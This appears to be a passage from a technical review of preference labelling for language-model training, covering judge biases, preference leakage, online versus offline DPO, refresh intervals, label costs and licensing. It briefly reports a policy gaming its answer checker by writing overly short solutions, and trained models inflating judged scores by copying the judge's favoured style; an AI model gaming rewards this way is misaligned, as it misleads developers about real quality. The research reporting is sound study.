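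For random errors, the benefit of using several judges depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time, which roughly halves the number of wrong labels. If they all make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 80% despite the cost of two extra verdicts.

The results on formatting suggest that panels of judges would reduce some biases but not others. Zhang and colleagues tested seven labellers, and six clearly preferred bold text, so a majority vote would have favoured it too. On emojis, three were clearly in favour and three clearly against, so a vote could cancel out much of the bias. Choosing judges from different companies therefore isn't enough, and developers would need to test candidate judges on pairs like these before combining them.

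### Preference leakage

A biased labeller can also make the trained policy look better than it is. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the model that supplies training data is related to the model that later judges the result. The two may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The trained model picks up style and wording that the judge scores highly, so its score rises without a matching improvement in quality.

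To measure this, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If two judges each give their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the average for each student is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

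| Models compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The students in the last row may still have had leakage despite their near-zero scores. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same habits, they will judge the students similarly, and the measure won't detect their common preference. Li and colleagues also found that leakage was greatest in the smallest students and increased with the proportion of training data that came from the related model.

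These students learned by imitating the large models' text, whereas in most online DPO the labeller only chooses between two responses, which conveys much less about its style. But DPO trains the policy directly on the labeller's preferences, so leakage could still be considerable. In DNO, leakage could occur through both text and preferences, because the stronger model writes some of the training responses as well as rating them.

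The usual safeguard is to use an evaluator unrelated to the labeller. He et al. followed this rule. Guo et al. followed it only partly, because their labeller and automatic evaluator both came from Google. Their human ratings are therefore stronger evidence than their automatic ones. Tsai et al.'s main results are the least protected, because GPT-4o was both labeller and evaluator.

An unrelated evaluator can reveal an inflated score, but it can't correct what the policy has learned. It may also share the labeller's bias towards long answers or bold text. Zhang and colleagues found that human raters also favour longer responses, bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 does.

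## Is labelling fresh responses worth its cost?

Training on fresh responses usually gives a better policy than training on a fixed dataset, even when the labels come from the same source. But each new run has to generate and label its own responses, while a fixed dataset can be reused across many runs. Whether fresh labels are worth the money depends on how much they improve the policy and on the price of a label, which has probably fallen a great deal since 2024.

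### Why online training does better

OAIF's comparison with offline DPO changed both the labeller and the responses. Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, in place of human judgement, to label response pairs from four public datasets. Offline training used these pairs directly, while online training used them only to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh responses. Both methods used the IPO loss, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

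The online policies generally did better at equal KL distance from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. This lead was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and general chat. The team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the gap. They then tested five other explanations.

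Online training might help only because it shows the policy a wider range of responses. To check this, the team saved all the pairs from an online run (about 128,000), shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs worked little better than the ordinary dataset, except on general chat. Both runs used the same responses and labels, so the difference came from when the policy saw them. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date.

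Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap either. The team took both responses in each pair from the final online policy and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model.

A third possible explanation was that a separate preference model ranks responses more accurately than an offline policy. It did, but this didn't explain the gap. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the responses they wrote. The online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked the dataset's pairs no better than chance. None of the policies could reliably rank their own responses, so methods that take labels from the implicit reward may be unreliable, although those methods used larger models and DPO.

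The team also replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. The gap remained on most tasks, so it isn't specific to losses that contrast two responses. But with this loss, the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training.

Finally, they tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew. Training on the shuffled pairs caught up with online training faster on two of the three tasks, so the order of the data may matter less for larger models.

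Offline training did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Developers need to sample these responses only once, before training begins. The experiments used small, old models, and Tang and colleagues measured each method's budget by KL distance instead of computing time, so the results don't show whether the gain from labelling fresh responses justifies the extra computation.

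### How often must the responses be refreshed?

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different refresh intervals $s$. The trained weights are copied to the model that writes the responses every $s$ updates. The offline runs used responses from the starting model and the same labeller as the other runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of freshness better than OAIF's does.

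They also tested GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises or lowers each one's probability according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If two of eight solutions are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct solution has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25.

The table shows results for models trained separately on mathematics (the first three columns) and on ordinary user requests (the last two). An older version of GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard.

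| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
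| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on every benchmark. In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. On user requests, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable. Training that refreshed every 10 updates scored seven points below fully online training on Arena-Hard, but the gap was less than two points when the older GPT-4 was the judge.

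The mathematics comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The team updated the reference model in the semi-online and online runs, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, but kept it fixed in the offline run. Part of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from updating the reference model. On user requests, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, and the gap between offline and online training was still large.

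A longer refresh interval saves waiting time but not labels, because every update still uses new responses.

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. GRPO learns from every response in its group, while DPO uses one pair, so each DPO update needs less memory. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made no substantial difference to DPO's results. However, DPO training often diverged suddenly. The team reduced this problem by raising epsilon, a setting in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero.

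### Does labelling by answer checking carry over?

In mathematics, an answer checker can label responses almost for free. Lanchantin and colleagues credit *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) with showing that iterative DPO on such labels can improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. Pang and colleagues also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This term didn't help in Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online runs, where the chosen responses weren't losing much probability anyway.

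For code, the checker can run the program. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage that rewards code only if it passes every test.

A correct answer doesn't always come from good reasoning. Lanchantin and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right option. The policy can also exploit a checker. Early in training, its shorter solutions were more likely to be correct, and in unstable runs it learned to write excessively short ones until its accuracy fell. About half of the mathematics prompts in each batch produced no preference pair because the policy's attempts were all correct or all wrong, but the policy still had to generate those attempts.

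Online training beat offline training on both kinds of task, but skills learned on one kind transferred poorly to the other. The next table compares online DPO trained on mathematics problems, user requests, or both. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks, so the AlpacaEval figures differ from those above.

| Training prompts | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
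| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% | 34.9 |
| User requests only | 35.0% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then user requests | 33.3% | 78.8% | 61.2 |
| Both mixed together | 57.3% | 65.6% | 57.1 |

Training only on mathematics brought small gains in chat, while training only on user requests lowered the mathematics score by 12 points. So although labels from an answer checker take little compute, they can't replace a judge for open-ended tasks. They are still useful alongside a judge, since mixing mathematics prompts with user requests kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and slightly improved the chat scores. The models trained in two stages had more training, which may explain some of their lead in chat.

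Online training can be expensive even when the labels are almost free. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a version of GRPO scored 32.45% on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. With 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for ordinary DPO. The paper attributes this change to the larger model solving enough problems to provide useful examples for its own training. The methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by less than half a point on general reasoning tests, which again suggests that gains on GSM8K transfer little to general reasoning.

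Fresh responses also can't help much on a task the model has already mastered. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the starting model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. On AIME 2026, a harder competition, GRPO beat DPO by only two problems out of 30. These two papers' results are for online GRPO, so they are indirect evidence about online DPO.

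### Fresh responses in a released model

A Swiss public project recently tested online DPO at a larger scale with its Apertus 1.5 models. For each prompt, the 8-billion-parameter policy generates 12 responses and the 70-billion-parameter policy generates 8. An LLM judge, Qwen3.6-27B, rates each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses form a pair.

The responses in the project's offline pairs come instead from 24 other models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, rates each response on four qualities. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training during development. The table shows average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a row.

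| Test | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Offline, then online | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development benchmarks | 51.4% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 8B, held-out benchmarks | 49.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| 70B, all benchmarks | 54.0% | 56.1% | 55.5% | – | 55.6% |

With the 8B model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about one point, and combining the two added one or two more. The combination trains on twice as many pairs at each step, which could explain some of its advantage. On later checkpoints, online DPO alone matched the combination, so the team chose the simpler method for the released 8B model.

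Offline training was better for chat. It raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from 20.4% to 49.9%, compared with 38.6% for online training. Many of the chosen offline responses came from much larger models, so the policy could learn from answers it would not have generated.

With the 70B model, offline training did better overall, but the online run used settings chosen for the 8B model. On an earlier 70B model, the same settings had shortened responses from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5% to 44.3%. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ avoided this, so the comparison probably underrates online training. The released 70B model was trained first with offline DPO, to restore the length of its responses, and then with online DPO at a lower learning rate.

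Before DPO, 10.6% of the 70B model's outputs were degenerate. Online training reduced this to 2.2%, while offline training left it at 10.6%. This fits the idea that a policy learns about its own mistakes mainly from its own responses.

Because of a programming error, some early "online" runs took all their responses from the initial policy instead of the updated one. The best of these runs still raised the 8B model's average by 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on other models' responses. A policy can therefore benefit from training on its own responses even if they are not refreshed. The team fixed the error before running the comparison in the table.

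### What do the labels cost?

GPT-4 labels cost 12 cents each in the D2PO experiments. At that price, labelling the 256,000 pairs that OAIF needed for a visible change would cost $30,720. This is only a rough guide, because it combines a 2024 price with the size of a different experiment.

Developers who run an open-weight judge on their own hardware pay for computing time instead. Each Apertus run covered 242,688 prompts in under 12 hours. The next table assumes the full 12 hours, four GPUs per node, and a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The dollar figures are proportional to the rental price.

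| | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated | 2.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Judge | 384 GPU-hours, about $1,150 | 768 GPU-hours, about $2,300 |
| Writing responses and training | 768 GPU-hours, about $2,300 | 6,144 GPU-hours, about $18,400 |
| Judge's share of the total | 33% | 11% |

For the 8B policy, a labelled pair costs about half a cent, even though the judge rates 12 responses to produce it. At this rate, OAIF's 256,000 pairs would cost about $1,200 to label, roughly a twenty-fifth of the earlier figure. Writing the responses and training the policy now cost more than labelling, especially with a large policy. A judge that reasons at length can need as many GPUs as the policy, which would make labelling a larger share of the total cost.

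The Apertus team reduced the compute needed for labelling in two ways. They asked for one rating per response instead of four, after finding that the four qualities being rated were strongly correlated. They also replaced a judge that needs four nodes with a smaller, newer one that fits on a single node. The new judge was more accurate on two public benchmarks for judges, JudgeBench (84.0% against 77.5%) and RM-Bench (83.3% against 79.3%), and about equal on a third. A label of similar quality therefore costs less now than 2024 prices suggest.

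Labelling an offline dataset can take more ratings than labelling fresh responses. For the Apertus offline dataset, the judge rated about 6.2 million responses on four qualities each, which makes roughly 25 million ratings. The online run for the 8B model needed 2.9 million. But developers can reuse an offline dataset to try different settings, and the team tried 60 combinations in one of their offline searches alone. A developer who can afford one online run may not be able to afford a search that thorough. Repeating the 8B online run 60 times would take up to 69,000 GPU-hours, or about $207,000 at the same assumed price.

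### Licences and ready-made data

The cheapest alternative to labelling fresh responses is a public dataset that already has labels, but some developers can't use one. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The project uses only models under open-source licences to build its training data. It excludes OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama because their terms conflict, or may conflict, with its plans to release models and data.

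The rule also applies to other people's datasets. If the project finds that an excluded model was used to build a dataset, it won't use that dataset, even if the dataset has a permissive licence. This would rule out UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. A project with such a policy can either label its own responses once before training or label new ones throughout. Both options need a judge with a suitable licence.
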